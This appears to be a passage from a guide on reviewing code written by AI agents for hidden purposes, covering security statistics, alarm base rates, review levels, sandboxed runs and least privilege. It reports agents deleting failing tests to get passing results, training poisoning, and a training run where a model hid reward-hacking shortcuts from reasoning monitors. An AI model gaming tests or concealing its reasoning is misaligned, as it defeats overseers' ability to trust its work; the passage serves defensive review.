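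The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in work that began in the early 1970s, offered a way to talk about a thing's aims without settling what goes on inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we rely on what its designers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. One of his main examples is a chess computer. Hardly any player could predict its moves from its circuits, but a player can do fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threats on the board.

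A description of what an agent is trying to do is useful to a reviewer if it helps predict the agent's behavior. For example, an agent that is trying to get a passing result may delete failing tests, so a reviewer would know to count the tests before and after the job.

Critics object that the intentional stance fits almost anything, since we could even say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Dennett accepted this example, but the design stance already explains a thermostat completely. Nobody has a comparable description of the billions of weights in a large model, so treating the model as an agent is more useful. The stance assumes rationality, so it works badly when a system doesn't behave rationally. A player whose chess computer makes senseless moves stops thinking about its strategy and looks for a bug. Similarly, when a flaw in a script would serve no plausible aim, the reviewer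 should look for copied code or a misread file.

Someone who rejects all talk of aims in models still has to deal with the aims of people. A script has no intentions, but like a forged letter it could serve the purposes of a person, such as the model's maker, someone who poisoned the training data, or whoever wrote a bug report that the agent read. The objection to talk of aims therefore rules out at most those that a model might acquire in training, and even there a reviewer can replace the word "aim" with a prediction about behaviour.

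### The cost of suspicion

A more practical objection is that looking for hidden purpose takes more work than it saves. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that the amount of code is growing faster than the capacity of security teams. It cites a finding that only 48% of respondents say they always check AI-assisted code before adding it to a project, though it advises readers to trust the direction more than the exact percentage. SRLabs presumably has an interest in the demand for audits, but its account of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, describes a real decision. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security bugs, which meant giving up an incentive for valid reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the goal was to reduce poor reports and the work of checking them.

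Suspicion can also damage the work. One task in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* asks for a function that stores a value from the user in the header of a web response. With a plain prompt, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B produced working code in all five attempts, but the code never checked the value for line breaks, which let an attacker add headers. When the researchers added descriptions of possible weaknesses to the prompt, the code blocked the attack, but in four of five attempts it also rejected the ordinary lists of preferred languages that the function was supposed to accept.

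Reviewers have limited time, and investigating a possible hidden purpose in the export script leaves less of it for finding ordinary flaws, which some of the code certainly has.

This objection is correct for much code. Whether it holds for a particular artefact depends on how many faults remain after testing, how many alarms are real, and how much harm a missed fault would cause.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

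Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, gives a name to the danger that remains when nobody is attacking. A program is a case of false security confidence (FSC) if it is functionally correct but fails a security check. The FSC rate is

FSC rate = programs that work but are insecure ÷ programs that work

The FSC rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, so it depends on how many programs work. Suppose models A and B each write 100 programs, and 20 of each model's programs work but are insecure. If 80 of A's programs work and only 40 of B's do, their FSC rates are 25% and 50%. A user who accepts whatever passes the tests will be wrong twice as often with model B, although the models look equally safe if those 20 programs are counted out of all 100. Ren recommends always reporting the rate together with the share of programs that work.

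Ren proposes the measure without reporting how common the problem is, but other experiments have measured it. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* used 119 short tasks with separate functional and security tests. Four freely downloadable models were given a plain prompt, and 29.2% of their working programs failed the security tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code in 84.7% of attempts and working, secure code in 81.2%, so about 4% of its working programs were insecure.

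On the much harder tasks that Wu and colleagues built around known vulnerabilities, the pass rates imply that between 66% and 73% of the best agent's working code was insecure. Sonnet 5.5 and the model behind that agent are both recent, so the difference between 4% and roughly 70% probably comes mostly from the tasks. To know its own rate, an organisation has to measure it on its own kind of work.

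Ren also defines a subset called FSC-hard, in which static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) finds nothing, but a test on the running program confirms that an attack is possible. A reviewer then gets two reassuring results about an insecure program. Ren counts a case as FSC-hard only if there is a working attack or a concrete demonstration of how an attack would reach the flaw, because suspicious-looking code alone does not prove that a flaw exists.

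#### Veracode's pass rates

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has tested models repeatedly since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. In each of 80 tasks, a model completes a function from a comment, in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python. Each function can be written correctly in a secure or an insecure way, and the prompts don't mention security. Veracode then uses its own scanner to check the answers for four kinds of flaw.

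The average pass rate was 55% in the spring and 56% in July, when Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored highest of 11 new models, at 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. It called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but its spring update had reported 70% to 72% for some GPT-5 models.

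Results for individual flaws changed much less than the average did. The July and October figures below are from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

| Flaw | Spring | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (input that changes a database command) | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (input that runs as code in a web page) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
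| Log injection (input that forges entries in a log file) | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Vonk could not reconcile the October average with the other figures. The four flaw rates average 50.4%, and a three-point rise in one of them would raise the average by less than one point. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so newer, stronger models may account for part of the increase. The spring figures have the same problem, since the four flaw rates average 49%, not 55%. Unequal numbers of tasks can't explain the difference, because the method gives every flaw 20 tasks.

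There are two more reasons for caution. Veracode reports that over 95% of the code is syntactically correct, but code can be syntactically correct without doing its job, so Veracode's pass rates are not FSC rates. The company also uses the product it sells to decide which code is secure. Vonk notes the October post's conclusion that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner does better than a top model without verification.

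The contrast between the flaws is more convincing than the average because it is large and hardly changed over three editions. Models usually avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography, where a familiar safe pattern exists. They usually fail on log injection, where somebody has to follow user input through several functions to where it ends up. Reviewers can therefore spend less time on familiar patterns and more on where outside input goes. For a waitlist form, Vonk followed the submitted address through the code and confirmed that it never reached the log.

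Vulnerabilities in AI-generated code don't suggest that the models are hiding anything, since people write insecure code too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports vulnerabilities in code from all seven tools tested, most of them of critical or high severity, but the tools are old and the researchers chose prompts that invite known flaws. The paper also summarises earlier comparisons with human programmers, whose results conflict. Asare and colleagues found that models did about as well as people on security. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference.

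#### Asking the model how sure it is

If models could recognise their own insecure code, a reviewer could concentrate on the programs the models were unsure about. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, using 36,000 short Python programs from three models. After a model wrote each program, they asked it in a separate request how likely the program was to be secure. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure are secure.

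All three models were overconfident. On average, the stated probability exceeded the actual share of secure programs by about 46 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 40 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 24 for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

Siddiq and colleagues also counted cases of "false trust", in which a model gave an insecure program at least an 80% chance of being secure. In one of their tables, these cases make up 17.5% to 38.3% of all the short programs, depending on the model. Another table gives a baseline of 9.0% to 16.9%. When the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects with many files, the rate was 70.1% to 83.2%, much higher than either baseline.

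The method probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers told the model to assume that the program worked, but they counted every broken program as insecure. A model's correct judgment that a program had no exploitable flaw could therefore still count as false trust because the program failed a functional test. The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

Still, the results don't support letting a model's confidence decide which code a person reads. Siddiq and colleagues used confidence to choose programs for automatic repair, which brought only limited improvement and often broke working code. Confidence is even weaker evidence about hidden purpose, because someone who tampered with the model could have influenced what it reports about itself.

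### How many alarms are real

Checking for hidden purpose is also difficult because harmful artefacts are probably rare. A hypothetical company receives 100,000 changes from agents in a year, 10 of them deliberately harmful. Its automatic check catches 80% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 2,000 | about 97,990 | 99,990 |

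The check raises about 2,008 alarms, and 8 of them are real. That is 0.4%, or one real alarm for every 250 false ones. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of harmful changes that the check catches, and f the share of harmless changes that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = b·s ÷ (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

The same check would work well for a common fault. If 5% of the changes contained an ordinary vulnerability, and the check had the same success rates for those, it would flag 4,000 vulnerable changes and 1,900 sound ones, so about 68% of the alarms would be real. A vendor's demonstration on a set of changes in which half are harmful would look even better, but it wouldn't show how the product performs when one change in 10,000 is harmful.

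A reviewer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look further, since it is far from proof. If a change is not flagged, the chance that it is harmful falls only by a factor of about five, from one in 10,000 to about one in 49,000.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. One with the same success rates would reduce the 2,008 alarms to about 46, of which 6 or 7 would be real. Two scanners that look for the same patterns do not make independent mistakes, and both may miss a fault that an attacker designed to avoid those patterns.

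### Comparing the loss avoided with the cost

An alarm that is almost always false can still be worth investigating. We don't evacuate a building because we think a fire is likely each time the alarm rings. What matters is whether the loss avoided exceeds the cost:

loss avoided = harmful changes caught × share that reviewers then recognise × loss from each

cost = cost of running the check on every change + number of alarms × cost of investigating one

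If running the check costs $1 per change and investigating an alarm costs $300, the company spends $100,000 on the check and about $602,000 on the alarms. If reviewers recognise every harmful change that the check flags, the company avoids eight losses, and it breaks even if each would have cost about $88,000. A defaced internal page costs less than that, so checking for such harms isn't worth the money. A theft of customer records could easily cost more.

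The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Loss per harmful change at which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | $88,000 |
| Only 1 of the 100,000 changes is harmful | $875,000 |
| The check catches 10% because attackers have prepared for it | $700,000 |
| Reviewers recognise only half of the harmful changes flagged | $176,000 |
| An independent second check, at $1 per alarm, runs before a person looks | $18,000 |
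| The check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless changes instead of 2% | $17,000 |

Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching the last two harmful changes, which would only lower the break-even point from $88,000 to about $70,000.

The base rate is the least reliable number, because nobody has measured how often real artefacts contain a deliberate hidden purpose. A company can avoid guessing it by calculating the break-even rate instead. If a harmful change would cost $1 million, the check pays for itself when more than about nine changes in a million are harmful. The company then only has to judge whether its own rate is likely to be higher or lower.

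The calculation leaves out some benefits and drawbacks. If the 10 harmful changes all came from one source, finding one might expose the others. A check with only a 20% chance of catching each change, independently of the others, would still have an 89% chance of catching at least one. But if the attacker knows which check the company uses, all 10 may get past it.

Reviewers may also find ordinary faults while investigating false alarms. If 5% of changes contain a vulnerability, about 100 of the 2,000 false alarms would contain one, and repairing these might be worth more than catching the rare harmful change. But 2,000 changes picked at random would contain about as many, so this is a reason to review code in general. Investigations also delay the flagged changes, some of which may be urgent repairs.

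An average can also be a poor guide for a company that could not survive the worst case. People insure their houses even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will claim, and a company can sensibly pay for checking for the same reason.

### Levels of checking

Few teams will do this calculation for every script, but it suggests what to ask about each one:

- **Stakes:** How much could the artefact damage if it failed or served somebody else?
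- **Reversibility:** Could anyone undo the damage? A team can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't recall leaked records.
- **Access:** Which data, passwords, machines and networks can the artefact reach? This limits how much harm it can do directly.
- **Number of users:** How many people or systems will depend on it? More users multiply the loss, and they also make the artefact a more attractive target, which raises the base rate.

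The answers can then set one of four levels, each of which includes the checks of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Typical artefact | Checks to add |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A throwaway script that one person runs on invented data, with no network access | Tests and a look at the output |
| Ordinary | An internal tool whose mistakes a colleague can undo | An automatic scan, a reading of the code, and the origin of every new package |
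| Heavy | Anything that handles customer records, money or passwords, or connects to outside machines | A recorded run in a closed environment, with an explanation for every unexpected file or connection |
| Full | Software that many organisations will install, actions that nobody can undo, or data that will train other models | A second version made independently, proofs of the most important properties where feasible, and a gradual release |

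A team should apply the highest level of checking that any one answer calls for. If it averaged the answers, a ten-line script with one user would seem fairly harmless even if it had access to every password in the company.

The export script needs heavy checking under this rule because it reads customer records and contacts a machine outside the company. This holds even though only one person asked for the script and all 12 tests pass. The reviewer needs to see what the script sends to that machine before anyone runs it on real data.

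The company could also reduce the script's access. If an administrator runs it on a separate machine that holds only the customer records and blocks all outside connections, the message can't leave. That leaves the exported file and what the package does on that machine, and ordinary checking may be enough for those. Restricting access often takes less work than investigating a purpose, and it works equally well against accidents.

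If small scripts never get more than light checks, an attacker knows where to hide something. A team can pick a few of these scripts at random for heavier checks. This will seldom catch a particular harmful change, but it shows how common ordinary faults are in scripts that nobody reads closely.

Levels also need to change when an artefact's use or setting changes. Ren separates general programming tasks from those that involve passwords, permissions and connections between services, because code that seems harmless alone can become a security risk in a real system. None of the seven checks that run before each update to Vonk's website concerns security. That was a deliberate choice when the site only displayed fixed pages, but it has since gained a search function and a waitlist, both of which accept text from strangers. The export script would also need a new decision if a colleague scheduled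 it to run every night for all of the company's subsidiaries, even if nobody changed its code.

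## Reading the code and the model's account of it

The export script needs heavy checking, including a person reading the code. A reviewer who starts at line 1 and looks for anything suspicious will find either nothing or far too much. Reading in a fixed order helps, because each step leaves less for the next one to cover.

### A reading order

The reviewer starts by comparing the change with the original request, checking every file the agent added, altered or deleted, including tests and settings. The agent's own summary can't replace this comparison because it may leave out extra things the agent did, as with the two deleted tests. If 170 of the export script's 200 lines do what was requested, which is to connect to the database, select the customers, arrange the columns and write the file, the reviewer needs an explanation for the other 30.

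The next step is to ask what each unrequested part is for. Some additions are good practice, such as a clear error message when the database is down, and a reviewer can usually say in one sentence what they do for the user. For the rest, it helps to remove the part and rerun the tests. If the script still exports the right file without sending its message, the team can leave the message out without knowing who wanted it there. They should keep a copy, though, in case the same source has affected other work. If the export fails without the unknown package, the package does some of the requested work, but it may do other things too.

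The reviewer then traces where sensitive data goes, starting with a search of the 200 lines for the outside address. If the address isn't there, the package may be sending the message, and reading the script won't explain it. If it is there, the reviewer works backwards from the line that sends the message to the origin of each value in it. Suppose the message contains a time, a row count and a job label, which all look harmless on that line. If the label comes from the name of the exported file, and staff name files after customers, an outsider can learn from the message who the customers are. The reviewer also works forwards from the customer records and the database password to every place they could end up, such as logs, error messages and temporary copies.

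The reviewer then checks permissions, constants and configuration. An export only has to read records, so a database login that can also change them is a fault, even if the script never changes any. Constants are fixed values in the code, such as addresses, dates and account names, and the reviewer asks where each one came from. A condition that compares an input with a fixed value needs particular attention, because the 12 tests may never trigger it. Configuration files can turn off a security check or make a program run every night, so a one-line change there may matter more than 100 lines of ordinary code.

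A strange constant may have no hidden purpose. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, watched programmers repair code from GitHub Copilot. In one task, Copilot had written the sample answers into the program, and a participant who saw the numbers 1, 2 and 3 assumed they had some special meaning.

Finally, the reviewer records what they found and who accepts responsibility for the script. The notes might look like this:

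| Part of the script | Requested? | What the code shows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, columns and output file | Yes | Matches the request | Accept |
| Unknown package | No | Writes the spreadsheet | Check its origin and watch it run |
| Message to an outside address | No | Sends a time, a row count and a label | Block it and find out who owns the address |
| Database login | Implied | Can change records as well as read them | Replace it with a read-only login |

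The notes should also name the colleague who read the script and state that nobody has yet read the package, which may be many times longer.

### What reviewers accept as enough evidence

Programmers usually review each other's work through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague has to approve before they join the shared code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they judge pull requests. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten that were written mainly by AI. Each person answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes, so the survey compares each reviewer's answers about one with the same reviewer's answers about the other.

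| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if one part can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
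| Rewrites part of any difficult logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Pauses because it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-written ones), but fewer of them considered tests sufficient for approval. These answers are compatible because a test written by the agent may share the code's mistaken assumption, so it can help a reviewer investigate but doesn't prove the code correct.

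Reviewers in the survey chose about three methods of checking difficult logic whether a person or an AI wrote the change, so the survey doesn't show that AI-written changes get more checks overall. With AI-written changes, running the code came earlier in their order of work, and understanding the change's intent from its description came later. Reading the description later is sensible if the agent wrote it, but the user's request is a separate document and still belongs at the start.

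Most of the reviewers' worries were about errors. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Only 9.5% raised security, safety or legal compliance, a category that included leaked passwords and malicious software. Reviewers who are looking for mistakes may well accept code that nobody requested if it works perfectly.

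Respondents reported what they think they do. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page as the one about AI-written changes, which may have encouraged people to look for a contrast. About half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of change.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It measured how willing reviewers were to accept, without requesting more explanation, changes that had already passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing when AI had written it. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), where 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

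### Whether a label changes the inspection

If reviewers are stricter with AI-written code, labelling it might lead to better inspection. Tang and colleagues tested this with 28 students, telling only half of them that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 never realised it. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the students who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects.

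Rahman and colleagues describe two other experiments with weaker results. Huang and colleagues gave 37 students pull requests with a man, a woman or a machine as the apparent author. The students accepted the machine's pull requests slightly less often, but the machine was an automatic repair tool from before language models. Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers a proposed revision randomly labeled as human or AI and found no statistically supported effect of the label on whether they accepted it. Developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

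The last experiment is the largest and the closest to an ordinary decision to accept or reject, so reviewers probably can't rely on a label to improve that decision. Smaller changes seem more promising. A reviewer can send back a sprawling change and ask the agent to split it, with each unrequested part in its own change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a lasting record of where code came from helps a team work out later whether a failure began with the model, a person's edit or a change in the environment, though a label doesn't verify anything. One pull request may combine a person's outline, a model's code and tests, and another person's repairs, which a single label on the whole request would hide.

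### How many flaws reviewers catch

Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct. Both are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many flaws there were.

Studies of real projects often measure what happens after a reviewer comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations. Projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions. More than 95% of AI comments were about improving code or detecting defects, while people also asked questions to understand the change. Questions such as "Why does this contact an outside address?" are the most likely to expose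 a hidden purpose.

OpenAI has built an AI code reviewer into its coding model, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reviews every pull request inside the company and, by October 2025, was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and permission to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A team that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it the surrounding code as well as the changes.

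Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment costs $50 and a false alarm wastes another $50 worth of attention. A comment about a bug that would cost $500 is worth making if it is more than about 18% likely to be correct. For a theft of customer records that would cost $100,000, a 0.1% chance is enough. A setting that suits everyday bugs would therefore suppress many comments about the export script that are worth reading. Teams can use written instructions to set how much the Codex reviewer reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to everything it finds. Code that needs heavy checking justifies a more sensitive setting, but reviewers still have to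 allow for the fact that few alarms are real when the harm is rare.

The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, so the other 54% is not a false-positive rate. The figures also leave out flaws the reviewer didn't comment on.

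None of these numbers measures how often a reviewer notices something planted on purpose. A team can estimate that rate by having a colleague add 20 known flaws to copies of old changes, mix the altered copies with untouched ones, and count how many flaws the reviewer finds and how many untouched changes the reviewer flags. Some of the 20 should be working additions that nobody requested, because a reviewer who is good at finding bugs may overlook those. The estimate will be rough. If the reviewer finds 12 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

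#### A reviewer from the same family as the author

The Codex author and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. If training led the model to treat an unsafe way of storing passwords as safe, the author will write it and the reviewer may approve it. The two may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. If someone poisoned the model's training, the reviewer is affected too, so its approval is particularly weak evidence that the code has no hidden purpose originating in the model itself. People have a similar problem with their own work. One of Tang and colleagues' participants found Copilot's code easier to check than their own because "debugging my own code, I would fall into the same traps".

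A reviewer from the same model family can still be useful. Finding a fault in a finished change usually takes less searching than writing the change, and authors acted on nearly half of the comments on Codex's own code.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on problems that people had confirmed. The reviewer found a consistently larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. Shared blind spots would produce that pattern, but so would Codex's remaining mistakes being harder to find. Because the problems came from comments by an earlier review model, the test leaves out any flaw that both reviewers miss, so it can't reveal the worst blind spots.

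The researchers acknowledge they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer finds problems in the two kinds of code, and so far they consider it similarly effective on both. The models in these tests are now a year old. For the export script, a reviewer model from a different company would at least not share weights with the model that wrote the script, though it was probably trained on much of the same public code.

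### The model's explanation and written reasoning

If a reviewer asks the agent why the script sends a message, the model generates its answer as new text, in the same way it generated the code. The answer may give the real reason or merely a plausible one. Reviewers seem to sense this. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 70.9% of respondents would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

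An explanation is most useful when it makes a claim the reviewer can check. "The message improves reliability" gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. If the agent says it took the address from the company's monitoring settings, the reviewer can look for the address there.

Roychoudhury and colleagues suggest a more systematic version, in which the agent works out what each function is meant to do and states what must be true before and after it runs. For the export function, it might state that afterward the file contains one row for each active customer and nothing has left the machine. The message would contradict the second condition, and the reviewer could see this without knowing anyone's motive. They also warn against overloading the reader, so a few such statements are better than long commentary.

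Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation, because the model produced it while choosing what to do. If it mentions copying an address from a tutorial, the reviewer has a good lead on where the address came from. A plan in the reasoning to hide the message from the user would be a much stronger reason for alarm than anything in the code.

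Training can make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on the model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

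Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't describe the Gemini models people use. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

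Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of tasks, and its reasoning never mentions one it didn't take. If the reasoning omits 11.2% of the shortcuts taken, then when a reviewer sees no mention of one, the chance that the model took one falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If it omits 36.4%, the chance falls only to about 3.9%. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is still useful evidence in the second case, but a reviewer who relies on it will miss about three times as many shortcuts.

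Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed yet. Anthropic's argument that its own models would probably give a harmful plan away therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another company's models.

A reviewer who has access to the reasoning should therefore save it and search it for the package and the address. A suspicious passage justifies a closer look at everything from that session. If there is no mention of the message in the reasoning, the reviewer still has to explain it from other evidence.

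### A person who answers for the code

A model can't be held accountable for its work a year later, so some projects make a person accountable instead. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules forbid AI agents to add this line and require the person who submits the change to review all the AI-generated code, add their own line and take full responsibility. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rules to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what they had agreed but didn't commit to enforcing it.

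The kernel's rules also require an assistant that finds a significant bug to try to write a small program that demonstrates it, and to stop if the bug turns out not to be real. The assistant must state what it couldn't build or test, and must never send a report itself. The rules recommend writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has the relevant context. That makes sense, but a reviewer should check the fix in a new session, because the original one may also contain a mistaken diagnosis.

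A signature is useful because someone then has a reason to read the code and can answer questions later, but it doesn't detect anything, and people can sign what they haven't read. The wording may affect how useful it is. When Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers would most like to see before they start, a named maintenance owner was about equally popular for human-written and AI-written changes. The statement "I can explain and maintain this change" was twice as popular for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, at 33.9% against 16.3%. It would be hard to sign that statement for the export script while nobody can explain the message.

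Kernel developers have found it harder to agree on disclosing which AI helped. The rules originally asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the model and its version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that naming models gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet said at least one maintainer was already removing the lines. Another proposal, *Documentation*, would have dropped the requirement because the data was flawed and its purpose unclear. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected in that discussion that the line was already useful for many changes in his parts of the kernel.

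Brauner's argument is reasonable for ordinary errors, since a reviewer has to read the code whichever model wrote it. It is weaker for hidden purposes, because if a company announced that one version of its model had been tampered with, a project that had recorded only "LLM" would have to recheck every AI-assisted change. The team with the export script can avoid this by recording the model's name and version next to the name of the person who accepted the script.

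## Running the code and recording its side effects

The reviewer has read all 200 lines of the export script, but nobody has read the package it installs. Running the script and the package together, on a machine where they can do no damage, takes less time than reading the package. It also shows the effects of any lines the reviewer read but misunderstood.

### An isolated run

The usual tool is a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and settings that can be created or deleted with a single command. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) used containers to study coding assistants, and the same setup works for a reviewer. Each session began in a new container with networking turned off. The container logged the files the assistant opened and the commands it ran, and Shan scored each session from these logs rather than from the assistant's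 account of what it had done.

For the export script, the reviewer starts a container and adds a small database of invented customers. One customer has a name that occurs nowhere else, and the database has a password made up for this test. If either appears in the outgoing message, the reviewer knows it came from this database. The reviewer lists every file in the container before installing the package, after installing it, and after running the script. Installation needs its own record because many packages run code while installing. Throughout, a tracing tool logs the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

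Cutting the network completely can end the run too early. In Shan's containers, 1,214 of 1,779 installation commands failed, nearly all because they couldn't download other packages they needed. A reviewer can download the packages first and then disconnect the container. A stand-in server inside the container can also help by answering at the outside address and keeping a copy of whatever arrives. Without one, the log shows that the script tried to send data but not what the data was.

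A container is enough for catching accidents, but it shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on. According to the documentation for gVisor, a tool that adds another layer of isolation, "Containers are not a sandbox". If the package might be malicious, the reviewer should run it under such a tool or on a separate machine, and keep real passwords out of that environment.

### Comparing the record with a list of permitted effects

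A log of a few seconds' work can run to thousands of lines, so the reviewer needs something to compare it with. OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, a project that looks for malicious packages in public collections, asks three things of each package: which files it accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. Running time and memory are worth adding. The reviewer writes down what the script may do under each heading before the run, using only the request, because it is easy to find a justification for an effect after seeing it. The result might look like this:

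| Effect | Permitted | Observed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files written | The export, in one folder | The export, and a settings file in the user's home folder | Open the settings file |
| Programs started | None | None | Accept |
| Connections | The customer database | The database, and the outside address once | Read the captured message |
| Running time | Under 5 seconds | 3 seconds, or 33 if the outside address doesn't answer | Remove the message or the wait |
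| Memory | Under 200 MB | 90 MB | Accept |

The captured message can confirm a suspicion raised by reading the code. If the reviewer names the test file after the invented customer and that name reaches the stand-in server, the script leaks customers' names. The running time also shows an ordinary fault, because the nightly export would stall for half a minute whenever somebody else's server was down.

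The reviewer still has to interpret any entry outside the list. Nong and colleagues point out that an execution trace shows what happened at run time but does not establish that it was a vulnerability. The settings file may hold only the package's preferences for date formats. Some entries come from the programming language itself, and the reviewer can identify those by first recording a script that only prints a word.

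A clean run only shows how the code behaves under the conditions tested. The reviewer can repeat the run with a different date, user name or database size, and should repeat it after every package update. OpenSSF's project tracks how packages change over time to catch previously safe software that begins to behave suspiciously. A small sandbox project documented on pkg.go.dev loads each package under several simulated operating-system identities, which could expose code that acts on only one of them.

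### Forbidding effects

Recording finds an effect only if it occurs during the test, while a restriction on the program's access works even if the effect first occurs a year later. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so nobody has to detect the effects that the environment forbids. The sandbox on pkg.go.dev applies this principle with an isolated network, a read-only file system with writable space only where needed, and a setting that stops programs from gaining extra permissions.

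The team can use the list of permitted effects to set these restrictions. The export script gets the read-only database login, limited to the columns in the export. It can write to one folder and connect only to the database server. It runs under an account that holds no other passwords, and the system stops it after a minute. With these restrictions, the outside message fails. The team should test them by trying a forbidden connection, because a mistyped rule may block nothing. They should also log refused attempts, since a script that tries a new address has changed in some way.

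Least privilege does not prevent misuse of access that the task requires. The script has to write customer records to a file, so no file permission will stop it from putting one customer's records into another customer's export. Restrictions also apply only on the machine where they are set, whereas a proof that the code cannot open a connection would hold wherever the code runs.

### The half-second delay in XZ Utils

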